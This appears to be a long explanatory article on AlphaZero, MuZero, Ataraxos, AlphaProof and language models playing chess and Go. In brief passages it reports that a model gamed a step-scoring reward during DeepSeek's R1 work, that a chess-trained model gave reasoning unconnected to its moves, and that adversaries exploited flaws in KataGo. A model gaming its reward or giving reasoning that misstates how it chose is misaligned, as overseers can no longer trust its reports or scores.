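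| Game | Training | Best moves in full games | Games without a mistake | Best moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Standard | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 59% |
| Connect Four | With solver | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 77% |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | Standard | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 50% |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | With solver | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 100% |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | Standard | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 40% |
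| Chomp, 10 by 11 | With solver | 100% | 60 of 60 | 83% |

In Connect Four, the standard program typically made its first mistake within the first few moves. The percentages may understate how well it played, because the solver ranks faster wins higher, so a slower winning move can count as a mistake. But the program also made moves that turned wins into draws or losses. In Chomp, it chose the wrong first move in every game on both rectangular boards. Kong and colleagues call its play strong in both games, but this description fits Connect Four much better than rectangular Chomp.

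Such mistakes can also give the value network misleading training labels. In 14.4% of the Connect Four positions that the solver classed as lost for the player to move, that player went on to win because the opponent also made mistakes. The value network then learns to predict a win from a lost position. The problem remained in the version trained with the solver, where the rate was 17.4%.

The solver's help made the biggest difference in Chomp, but even the version that played 60 perfect games on the 10-by-11 board chose a best move in only 29 of 35 random positions. It had apparently learned the positions that arise in its own games better than the game as a whole. AlphaZero-style training can still reach perfect results without a solver in some games, as Jones found in Hex on small boards. The new study covers only two small games, with three training runs per version, and does not show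 how more search or larger networks would change the results.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

These flaws do not make KataGo weak against ordinary play. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat it 2–1 in Seoul, but only with a handicap. Shin began each game with two black stones on the board:

| Game | Date | Shin's handicap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | Two stones | KataGo won by resignation |
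| 2 | 19 July | Two stones | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 3 | 21 July | Two stones | Shin won by 11.5 points |

The handicap is easy to miss in reports of the first game, such as *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026), which focuses on Shin's loss. But a photo caption in *신진서, 바둑 AI 카타고 꺾고 역전승…'2승 1패'* (강, 2026) describes the whole series as a two-stone match. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) reports that the second game kept the same handicap as the first, which it puts at about 17 points.

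The time limits also favoured Shin, who had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not search while Shin was thinking, whereas AlphaGo had kept searching during its opponents' turns. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that the organisers chose the handicap and time limits to give both sides roughly equal chances.

Headlines often omit the handicap, as in PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. The article also calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, although Pelrine and others had already done so with the ring attack.

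Shin started the third game with an 18.5-point lead and an estimated 99% chance of winning, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). That estimate presumably assumes that both sides play at about KataGo's level. Shin's chance was probably lower, since he had lost the first game with the same handicap. He finished 11.5 points ahead, so KataGo recovered about 7 points, compared with about 12 in the second game. These figures are only a rough guide to strength, because a player who is ahead may give up points to play safely.

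Shin won the third game by securing territory and avoiding major fights, and he is not reported to have used a ring attack. The match therefore measures KataGo's ordinary strength. It suggests that KataGo's advantage over the best human player is worth roughly two stones under these time limits, though three games are too few for a precise estimate. Pelrine beat a KataGo bot even after giving it nine stones, which shows that this advantage offers little protection against someone who knows the flaw.

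## What the design needs from its task

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but DeepMind built some knowledge of Go into it. Silver and colleagues list that knowledge in the AlphaGo Zero paper because anyone applying the method to another game would have to replace each item.

### What DeepMind built in

The program had the exact rules, so it could list the legal moves, work out the position after any of them and recognise the end of the game. A game ended after two passes or 722 moves (twice the number of points on the board).

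Go has a scoring method that needs no judgement. Human players usually stop once the borders are settled and agree on which stones are dead, but a beginner program playing almost at random often stops with nothing settled. DeepMind therefore used Tromp-Taylor rules in training and in the search, although official matches used Chinese rules. Tromp-Taylor rules count every stone left on the board as alive, so a computer can score any position.

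The network's input was 19 by 19, like the board. DeepMind also used the symmetries of Go, which include colour as well as the rotations and reflections mentioned earlier. Swapping the colours affects only the compensation points, so the network always received the position from the point of view of the player to move.

DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero no advice on choosing moves. The program could fill in its own *eyes*, the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive, although all earlier programs had ruled out such moves. But DeepMind did use an automatic method to tune the search settings for the strongest play in Go.

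### Five conditions

The list suggests what a task must provide before the same design can work:

- The program needs a simulator, so that it can find out what a move leads to without playing it.
- A computer must be able to determine the result.
- Both players must see the whole position. Otherwise, the search cannot give each position a single value.
- The number of possible moves must be manageable, since the network has one output for each.
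- Games must be cheap enough to play in very large numbers.

The last condition matters because training takes so many simulations. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run, which took over a trillion simulations, assuming 150 moves per game. A robot that needed one second to try each move in the real world would take about 37,000 years to try that many.

Automatic scoring can also cause problems, because a scoring rule that suits a computer may not be the one people care about. KataGo's first adversary exploited such a rule by getting KataGo to pass too early.

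### In what sense AlphaZero is general

AlphaZero showed that the method does not depend on Go. Silver and colleagues point out in their 2017 paper that Go suits convolutional networks unusually well. Go's rules are the same everywhere on the board, captures depend on neighbouring points, and every game ends in a win or a loss. In chess, pawns move in only one direction, a queen can cross the board in one move, and many games are drawn.

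Apart from the root noise, the main change between games was in the network's input and output, which had to describe each game's pieces and moves. The table gives these differences and the results of both rounds of matches:

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input planes | 119 | 362 | 17 |
| Moves the policy output can represent | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
| Root noise parameter | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
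| Training time, 2017 | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Training games, 2017 | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Wins–draws–losses in 100 games, 2017 | 28–72–0 | 90–2–8 | 60–0–40 |
| Training time, 2018 | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| Result, 2018 | 155 wins, 6 losses in 1,000 games | Won 91.2% | Won 61% |

The opponents were Stockfish, Elmo and the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. The 2018 figures come from *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018). The much longer Go training in 2018 barely changed the result against AlphaGo Zero.

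The network represents chess moves as a stack of 73 boards. The square shows which piece to move, and the board gives the direction and distance, so the network has $8 \times 8 \times 73 = 4{,}672$ outputs. The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest. DeepMind also tried a plain list of moves for chess and shogi. The list trained slightly more slowly but reached almost the same final strength, so the design does not need a board-shaped output.

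AlphaZero is general only as a training method. DeepMind trained a new network for each game, so nothing learned in chess made shogi easier to learn. If someone changed the rules of chess, the search could follow the new rules at once, but the network's priors and values would still reflect the old ones. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems often fail on slightly modified tasks and describe AlphaZero as a step towards solving that problem.

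### MuZero: learning the simulator

The search needs to predict what a move leads to, but people do not have to program the prediction. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, learns it with three functions:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\ldots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

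The *representation function* $h$ turns the observations so far, such as recent board positions or screen images, into a set of numbers called a hidden state. The *dynamics function* $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The *prediction function* $f$ takes a hidden state and gives a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a position.

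To look three moves ahead, MuZero runs $h$ once and $g$ three times, and uses $f$ to evaluate the hidden states along the way. The search is otherwise close to AlphaZero's.

During training, the program takes a position from a finished game and feeds the next five actions through $g$. At each step, it compares the predictions with what happened in the game:

$$l = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\left[l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\right] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

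The three terms in brackets measure the errors in the reward, the value and the policy. Here $u$ is the actual reward, $z$ is the value target and $\pi$ again comes from the search. No term requires the hidden state to resemble a board or a screen, so in a video game it can omit scenery that never affects the score.

Video games needed two further changes. They award points throughout and can last half an hour, so the value target adds up the rewards over the next $n$ steps and then uses the search's own estimate $\nu$ for the rest:

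$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

With $\gamma = 0.997$, a reward 100 steps later counts for about 74% as much as an immediate one. Scores also have no fixed range, so an average value of several thousand would far outweigh the bonus in PUCT. MuZero therefore rescales the values in its tree to between 0 and 1.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go when both used 800 simulations per move. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% on a scale where 100% is a human tester's level. The best earlier program, R2D2, which does not plan ahead, had a median of 1,921%, and MuZero beat it in 42 of the games.

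MuZero's learned model was reliable in Go. MuZero had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, but with up to 10 seconds per move it still played as well as AlphaZero, which used the exact rules. In Atari games, longer searches helped only slightly, and the gains stopped at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the model was less accurate in Atari. The policy also played well there without search, which fits the finding by Hamrick and colleagues that search during play matters little in most of the tasks they tested.

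### What MuZero still needs

MuZero does without the rules only during its search. It still plays its training games in a simulator, which supplies the legal moves in the current position and the result of the game. Deeper in the search tree, the search doesn't exclude illegal moves, but the network learns to give them very low probabilities because they never occur in its training games. The search can also continue past the end of a game, where the network learns to keep predicting the same value.

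The design still needs large numbers of games that take little time and compute to play. MuZero's main training run used 20 billion frames for each Atari game, or about ten and a half years of play at the console's 60 frames per second. MuZero Reanalyze, a version that needs less data, searches old games again with the latest network to get better training targets. It used 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play, and reached a median human-normalized score of 731%.

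The original model also predicts a single outcome for each action, so it cannot represent a roll of the dice. The method does not directly address games like poker.

Planning with a learned model can also be slow, because each hidden state depends on the one before. *TransZero* (Malmsten and Böhmer, 2025) uses a transformer to compute a whole branch of the tree at once. In a simple simulated moon-landing task, it trained about 11 times faster than MuZero and reached the same score. In a small grid world, it was about 2.5 times faster. Nobody has yet shown such gains in a game as complex as Go.

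### Why hidden information breaks the search

In Go, the value of a position does not depend on what the players might have done in other positions. AlphaZero's search relies on this when it stores one average value for each move. In games with hidden information, such an average can be meaningless.

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both pieces, and the lower-ranked one usually leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the opponent's Flag.

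Suppose a player advances an unrevealed piece. If this player only advances strong pieces, the opponent should retreat, so advancing a weak piece would be a good bluff. If the player bluffs too often, the opponent should attack. The value of the advance therefore depends on how often the player would make the same move with other pieces. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*.

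Guessing the hidden pieces, running an ordinary search for each guess and averaging the results gives estimates that are too optimistic. Suppose the enemy Flag is equally likely to be in either of two places, and the player has time to attack only one. Whether a guess puts the Flag on the left or the right, the search finds a win by attacking there. A waiting move that keeps both attacks possible therefore looks like a certain win, although the real chance is 50%, because the player still won't know where to attack.

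Earlier poker programs avoided this error by reasoning about every hand a player might hold. That is practical in Texas hold'em, which has 1,326 possible hands, but Stratego has more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements. DeepMind (2022) thought game tree search could not scale to Stratego and built DeepNash without it.

### Ataraxos

Ataraxos, a program by Sokota and colleagues, brought search back in a different form. It trains without search, by playing against itself and raising the probability of moves that lead to wins. As in matching pennies, the policy could easily cycle between strategies without settling, so the training limits the size of each change and penalises the policy for moving too far from random play. Both the limit and the penalty are large early in training and smaller later.

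Once training is complete, a separate *belief network* learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. The self-play records contain the correct answers. In a match, Ataraxos then chooses each move in three steps:

1. It uses the belief network to draw many possible arrangements of the enemy pieces.
2. For each move it is considering, it plays the game forward for up to 40 turns from these arrangements. The move network chooses for both sides, and the program averages the network's predictions for the final positions.
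3. It raises the probabilities of moves with high averages, while staying close to the network's original policy, and draws its move at random from the result.

The simulated players choose their moves using only what each of them could see, so they cannot use the guessed location of the Flag to attack it. The random choice in the last step also matters, because if a player always moved its pieces in the same way, an opponent could recognize the pattern.

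Sokota and colleagues measured what the search adds:

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Network without search | 2,095 |
| Full search | 2,218 |
| Search with guesses that assume a random opponent | 2,148 |
| Search without the penalty for leaving the network's policy | 1,733 |

The full search adds 123 rating points, enough to win about 67% of games against the bare network. This is far less than the 2,130 points it adds in AlphaGo Zero, although the randomness in good Stratego play makes rating gaps smaller. The design also limits the gain, since the search imitates only one further step of training. Without the penalty, the program became 362 points weaker than the bare network because it adapted too closely to the simulated opponent and found moves that did not work against others.

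Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, over three weeks in 2025, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* explains that the program kept the same strategy throughout, and that Niemeijer knew this and could look for weaknesses. That makes the result more convincing, but 20 games against one person are a much milder test than KataGo faced from the trained adversaries that beat it.

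Niemeijer also played the program with and without search in Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces per player. The network alone won 26 games, lost 21 and drew 3. With search, the program won 31, lost 14 and drew 5, even though Niemeijer had by then played 50 games against a similar opponent.

Ataraxos still depended on generating games cheaply. It trained on 163 million games, which a simulator running on graphics chips made affordable. Training cost less than $8,000 in total, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash.

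Other programs have handled hidden information both with and without search. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) used new search methods to build Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used no look-ahead in a strategy game with a partly hidden map. They trained their network with a policy gradient for seven days on four GPUs, and it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Self-play learning can therefore work with hidden information, although AlphaZero's search in its plain form cannot.

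### Turning a problem into a game

Some problems outside games also have exact rules and a result that a computer can check. DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) treated the search for faster matrix multiplication as a game for one player. A three-dimensional table of numbers, $T$, represents the multiplication, and the program tries to write it as a sum of simple terms:

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{R} u_i \otimes v_i \otimes w_i$$

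In each move, the player chooses three lists of numbers, $u$, $v$ and $w$, and subtracts their product from the table. If the table contains only zeros after $R$ moves, the moves describe a correct method that uses $R$ multiplications, so a shorter game gives a faster method. For 4-by-4 matrices in arithmetic with only 0 and 1, AlphaTensor found a method with 47 multiplications. The best method known before it needed 49.

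Mathematical proof is a harder case. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in Lean. Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language.

In AlphaProof's game, a position consists of the available facts and the goals still to prove. A move is a *tactic*, a short command that Lean carries out, such as applying a known theorem or splitting a goal into parts. Lean rejects invalid tactics and confirms when the proof is complete. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, so the value of a position estimates how many more steps the proof needs.

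Some tactics split a goal into several subgoals, and AlphaProof must prove all of them. If one subgoal needs three steps and another needs five, the position's value is −5, the value of the subgoal with the longer proof. This rewards the program for splitting a problem into subgoals of similar difficulty. The search tree has to treat subgoals differently from alternative tactics, because only one of those tactics needs to succeed.

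### How AlphaProof learned

Lean provides the simulator and the result, and it hides nothing. But a tactic is a piece of text, so no network could have one output for each possible move. A random network would also almost never write a valid tactic. AlphaProof therefore starts as a language model with 3 billion weights, trained in three stages:

1. It learned to predict the next piece of text in about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of code and mathematics.
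2. It learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library.
3. It learned from its own attempts at proofs, as AlphaZero learns from its own games.

During the search, AlphaProof's network generates several tactics for each position instead of rating a fixed list. It generates more at positions that the search visits often. Like AlphaZero, AlphaProof combines a policy, a value and a search, but its training does not start from random play.

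It also needed problems to practise on, because each proof starts from a particular statement, whereas every game of Go starts from the same empty board. People had written few suitable statements in Lean, so Hubert and colleagues used a language model to translate about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements. Mistranslations did little harm because the program could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements. This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, or 4,000 chips running for 20 days.

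Training also made the search more efficient. With 300 simulations, the final network solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems, more than earlier versions solved with far longer searches.

### Training during the test

If a long search fails, AlphaProof can keep learning while it works on the problem. A language model writes many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trains on them with the same method as before. The equivalent for a Go program would be to stop before a difficult move and train for days on similar positions.

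Hubert and colleagues tested both methods on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), excluding geometry, and from the Putnam competition for university students:

| Average computation per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
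| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Giving the search 360 times as much computation raised the share of problems solved by about 11 percentage points in each competition. Training on variants added another 15 to 17 points, but used 1,000 times as much computation as the longer search. The table does not show how a search with that much computation would have done.

### The 2024 Olympiad

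In July 2024, DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of that year's six Olympiad problems. AlphaProof solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, including the hardest of the six, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, which was in the silver-medal range and one point short of gold. General language models have since passed that level.

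The conditions differed from those for human contestants. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. Some problems asked for an unknown answer, such as all functions with a certain property, but Lean can only check a definite statement. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro therefore proposed hundreds of possible answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. Each of AlphaProof's three solutions took two to three days of training on variants of the problem, while contestants have nine hours for all six problems.

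AlphaProof's results also varied by subject. After the longest training on variants, it solved 75.7% of the past IMO problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics. All these problems use concepts that Mathlib already contains. Hubert and colleagues note that research mathematics also involves developing new concepts and judging which questions are interesting, and Lean cannot check whether a program has done either well.

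## How general language models compare

General language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, predict the next token of a text. They have no built-in board and no output reserved for chess moves, but they can play by writing moves as text. Their design resembles AlphaZero's in some ways, and comparing the two helps explain these models' strengths and weaknesses.

### Reasoning and sampling as search

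The prediction of the next token works like a policy. The model gives every possible token a probability, and the probability of a longer piece of text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(x_1,\ldots,x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

A language model that answers immediately is close to a network without search. If it gives "N" a probability of 0.4 and then "f3" a probability of 0.5, it plays the knight move Nf3 with probability 0.2.

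Most current models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. Each token takes one forward pass, and later passes can use the tokens produced by earlier ones, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning take 10,000 forward passes in sequence. A model may use that text to propose a move, look for the opponent's reply, find a problem and return to an earlier candidate.

A third way to spend computation is to sample many answers and check them. If each answer is right with probability $q$, and the answers are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right is

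$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

With $q = 0.05$ and $k = 50$, the chance that at least one answer is correct is 92%. But a correct answer helps only if there is a way to pick it out of the 50.

Language models differ from AlphaZero in several ways. AlphaZero gets every future position from the exact rules, while a language model has to keep track of the board in its own text and can make mistakes. AlphaZero's fiftieth simulation depends on the results of the first 49, through the visit counts and average values. Fifty separate answers from a language model don't use one another's results, and within a single answer no rule like PUCT decides which line to explore further. A language model also often lacks a reliable value estimate. A Go program can play on until the rules determine the result, but there are no equivalent rules for judging whether a half-finished argument is going well.

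### Chess from o3 to Gemini 4

In August 2025, Google and the data-science platform Kaggle held a chess exhibition for eight general language models. OpenAI's o3 won, beating Kimi K2, o4-mini and Grok 4 by 4–0 each, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*. *OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro came third after beating o4-mini 3.5–0.5.

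Twelve games against three opponents are weak evidence of a model's strength. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* says the official ranking came from a separate event in which every model played every other. Chessdom reports the resulting ratings, estimated on a human scale, as 1,686 for o3 and 1,395 for Grok 4, roughly the level of club players. Many of the models at the exhibition made illegal moves or simple blunders. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), a benchmark, o3 was the only model rated above the average chess.com player, whose rating is 611.

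Those results are out of date. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the Kaggle ranking, according to Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. A public leaderboard, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, had these figures in mid-November 2026:

| Model and reasoning setting | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal at first attempt | Price per game |
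|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 2,243 | 2,038–2,449 | 13 | 99.8% | $0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 2,178 | 1,973–2,384 | 18 | 99.7% | $3.95 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1,996 | 1,895–2,096 | 61 | 99.5% | at least $1.58 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 1,867 | 1,637–2,098 | 11 | 98.2% | about $2.09 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct (2023), no reasoning | 1,643 | 1,545–1,741 | 118 | 99.6% | $0.04 |

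The best general models have therefore gained several hundred points in a little over a year (o3 has 1,334 on this leaderboard). The order at the top is uncertain because the intervals overlap and the newest models have played few games.

Even a small rate of illegal moves adds up over a game. If errors are independent, a model whose moves are legal 99.5% of the time has an 82% chance of getting through a 40-move game without attempting an illegal move. At 98.2%, the chance is only 48%. The same weakness matters more when the model reasons about positions several moves ahead, because nobody corrects its errors there.

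GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, the oldest model in the table, writes its move without reasoning, yet it outranks GPT-5.6 Sol, which is rated 1,587 at its high setting. GPT-4, from the same company and the same year as GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, is rated 6. Greater general ability evidently does not always mean greater chess ability, most likely because the models saw different amounts and forms of chess in training.

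### What reasoning adds, and what it costs

The same leaderboard lists many models at more than one reasoning setting. The pairs below have at least 30 games at each setting:

| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning | Price per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 487 (none) | 1,430 (high) | $0.21 → $3.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 645 (none) | 1,072 (high) | $0.89 → $1.34 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 623 (medium) | 1,963 (high) | $0.26 → $2.19 |
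| GPT-5.5 | 523 (low) | 501 (extra high) | at least $0.50 → at least $4.20 |

For Gemini 3 Pro the gain is 1,340 points, comparable to what search added to the first AlphaGo, although the scales differ. For GPT-5.5, reasoning that cost about eight times as much added nothing. A longer tree search can also fail to help, as earlier sections showed, but on average PUCT directs the extra simulations to useful parts of the tree, while extra text has no such tendency.

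Specialists are still far ahead. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, put general models and a Leela network on one scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rating of 2,201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2,071. The Leela network had 2,987 without any search, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026). A gap of 786 points means that Gemini 3.1 Pro would score about 1% against a network that plays from a single forward pass. (Sol's rating is nearly 500 points higher here than on the public leaderboard, while Gemini's is about the same, so figures for one model can depend heavily on the test.)

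The gap in cost is larger still. Over a 40-move game, Gemini 4 Carbon costs about 0.9 cents per move and GPT-6 Astra at least 4 cents. Braun's low-cost chess program, described earlier, trained for 480 GPU-hours at about 9 cents each, so its whole final training run cost about as much as 27 games by GPT-6 Astra. At the same hourly rate, the price of one Gemini move buys almost six minutes on a GPU, enough for about 3,000 of the 400-simulation Leela searches that Ruoss and colleagues timed at 117 milliseconds. This estimate is rough because the chips differ and the model prices include a profit margin, but it would have to be off by a factor of thousands for a Leela search to cost as much as a language model's move.

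This comparison leaves out the general model's other abilities, including writing a chess program. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) tested chess engines that AI coding agents had written in many programming languages. The best, in Java, reached a rating of about 2,096 against calibrated opponents, while the weakest reached a few hundred points or could not win a game. Once such an engine exists, each move takes very little computation, so a general model may do better to write an engine than to play chess itself.

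### Go problems

Go is harder for general models. *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on life-and-death problems, in which the player must find the move that saves or kills a group of stones. The model chose from four candidate moves in one version, where guessing would score 25%, and had to find the move itself in the other.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 80% of the easy problems with four choices and 19% of the hard ones without choices. Kimi K2.5, the strongest open model on the easy problems with choices, solved 52% of them, but only 27.8% of the easy problems and 4.4% of the hard ones without choices. A list of choices narrows the moves to consider, as a policy network does, and these models lose much of their accuracy without it.

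Bai and colleagues also turned each model's written reasoning into a search tree, with the moves it considered as branches, and scored how well it spent its effort:

$$\text{SearchE} = 100\left[0.5(1-w) + 0.3h + 0.2(1-r)\right]$$

Here $w$ is the share of effort wasted on wrong first moves, $h$ measures whether the right move came up first, and $r$ is higher the later the right move appeared among the candidates. The first term measures where the visits go, and the other two measure the quality of the priors. Kimi K2.5 scored 39.9 on easy problems with choices and 10.4 on hard problems without them. Most models resembled an unguided tree search much more than they resembled KataGo, with both reference programs running 200 simulations per problem. Stronger models found the right move earlier and stayed with it, but longer reasoning did not necessarily mean better search.

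Some companies publish only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the trees for those models are incomplete. The test also predates Gemini 4, GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2. Chess ratings jumped during 2026, so these newer models' Go results may differ.

General language models can learn Go if they are trained on expert knowledge of the game. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used KataGo to annotate 10 million positions, then trained a language model on these annotations mixed with reasoning about mathematics and code. They then used reinforcement learning, with the highest reward for KataGo's first choice and lower rewards for its other candidates. The resulting model, LoGos, named one of KataGo's candidate moves in 88.6% of test positions, compared with 67.4% for a KataGo network that imitates beginners and 34.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general model they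 tested.

When Ma and colleagues skipped the annotations and started reinforcement learning from ordinary models, none reached the beginner's level. LoGos kept its ability in mathematics and programming, which no AlphaGo network had. Ma and colleagues describe its play as professional level, but the test is lenient. It accepts any of up to ten candidate moves listed by KataGo, and a player who chooses reasonable moves nine times out of ten can still lose because of the tenth.

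Strong amateurs also checked the explanations LoGos gave. It chose a correct move in 218 of 226 cases, but its explanation was correct in only 121 of those 218.

### Does the written reasoning choose the move?

Kelly takes the familiar chess ideas in Gemini's written thoughts, such as pawn structure and king safety, as a sign of strategic reasoning. LoGos's explanations suggest some caution, since a model can find a good move and give a bad reason for it. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* tested this directly by training the same small language model (7 billion weights) on different kinds of chess text.

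One data set gave only the best move in each position, while another gave the best line, four to six moves by the two sides together, followed by the change in Stockfish's evaluation. After training on one of these data sets, each version of the model practised with reinforcement learning, which rewarded good answers but did not constrain the reasoning. The two versions ended up about equally strong. The version trained on best lines usually played the move its written reasoning led to, whereas the version trained on best moves often played a good move that its reasoning did not support, and its play kept improving anyway. The researchers suspect that it had in effect already chosen the move and was rationalising it. Another language model judged whether reasoning and move agreed, so the exact rates are less reliable than the overall difference between the versions.

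In the most direct attempt to teach search, the researchers trained the model on alpha-beta searches written out in ordinary language, with correct lines, values and pruned branches. This made the model worse. To measure how much a model could learn from each kind of text, the researchers trained a separate, much smaller model on it. The small model learned to predict 71% of the tokens in the written searches with almost complete certainty, compared with 24% for the best-line data. Most of the search text consisted of stock phrases connecting the moves, which the small model quickly memorised. A model apparently learns little about chess from a written search if few of the words depend on the position.

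### Search around a model and inside it

Despite that failure, language models can be combined with tree search. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) used the architecture of Google's Gemini models but trained the network from scratch on game text alone. Given a position, the network writes the best moves and an estimated chance of winning for each, having been trained to match Stockfish's evaluations. Given a position and a move, it can also write out the new position, so it supplies the rules as well as the policy and the value.

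In *external* search, an ordinary program runs Monte Carlo tree search and calls the network at each new position. The program bases the priors on the network's estimated values and gives every other legal move a small probability. Like MuZero, the search needs no game engine, and it discards any position the network outputs in an invalid format. The network updated the board correctly in essentially all tested puzzle positions and in 99.6% of random arrangements that would never occur in a game.

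| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Network alone | 2,923 |
| With 100 simulations | 2,988 |
| With 500 simulations | 3,131 |
| With 2,000 simulations | 3,209 |
| Stockfish at its top level, 2 seconds per move | 3,474 |

The search adds 286 points, much less than in AlphaGo Zero, but the network is already strong and frequent draws compress ratings in chess. The ratings also don't account for the time a large network needs. Schultz and colleagues acknowledge that their program could not search this much at blitz speed.

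In *internal* search, the network writes the tree itself. The researchers converted minimax trees into text, trained the network on them, and had it produce a tree and a final move in one answer. It wrote a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time, and it played better when they asked for a larger tree. In one position, it first ranked a queen move highest, but after searching one move further along its three best lines, it found the only winning move.

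This result may differ from the failure with written alpha-beta searches because the two studies used very different texts and players of different strength. Schultz and colleagues' trees contain almost nothing except positions, moves and values, and their network could already judge positions well before it saw any tree. The other study gave long passages of prose to a weaker player.

Neither form of search produced a general model. The network handles only games and cannot hold a conversation. Schultz and colleagues leave open how to design a good value function for general conversation.

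### Why tree search did not scale for DeepSeek-R1

The missing value function was also the main obstacle when the Chinese company DeepSeek tried an AlphaZero-like method on general reasoning. Its model R1, released in January 2025, learned to reason by a simpler method. For each problem, the training program samples a group of complete answers, scores each one and compares it with the rest of the group:

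$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

If one answer in four is right and earns a reward of 1, it gets $A = 1.73$ and the others get $-0.58$. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the right answer and lowers it for those in the wrong answers. The first AlphaGo used the same policy gradient, but with the value network as the baseline instead of the group's average. R1's training resembles that of the 2016 self-play policy much more than that of AlphaGo Zero.

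DeepSeek's report on R1 also describes failed attempts, including one that used a model to score each step of the reasoning. Defining a step is hard in general, and telling whether an unfinished step is right is harder. The model being trained also learned to earn high scores without reasoning better.

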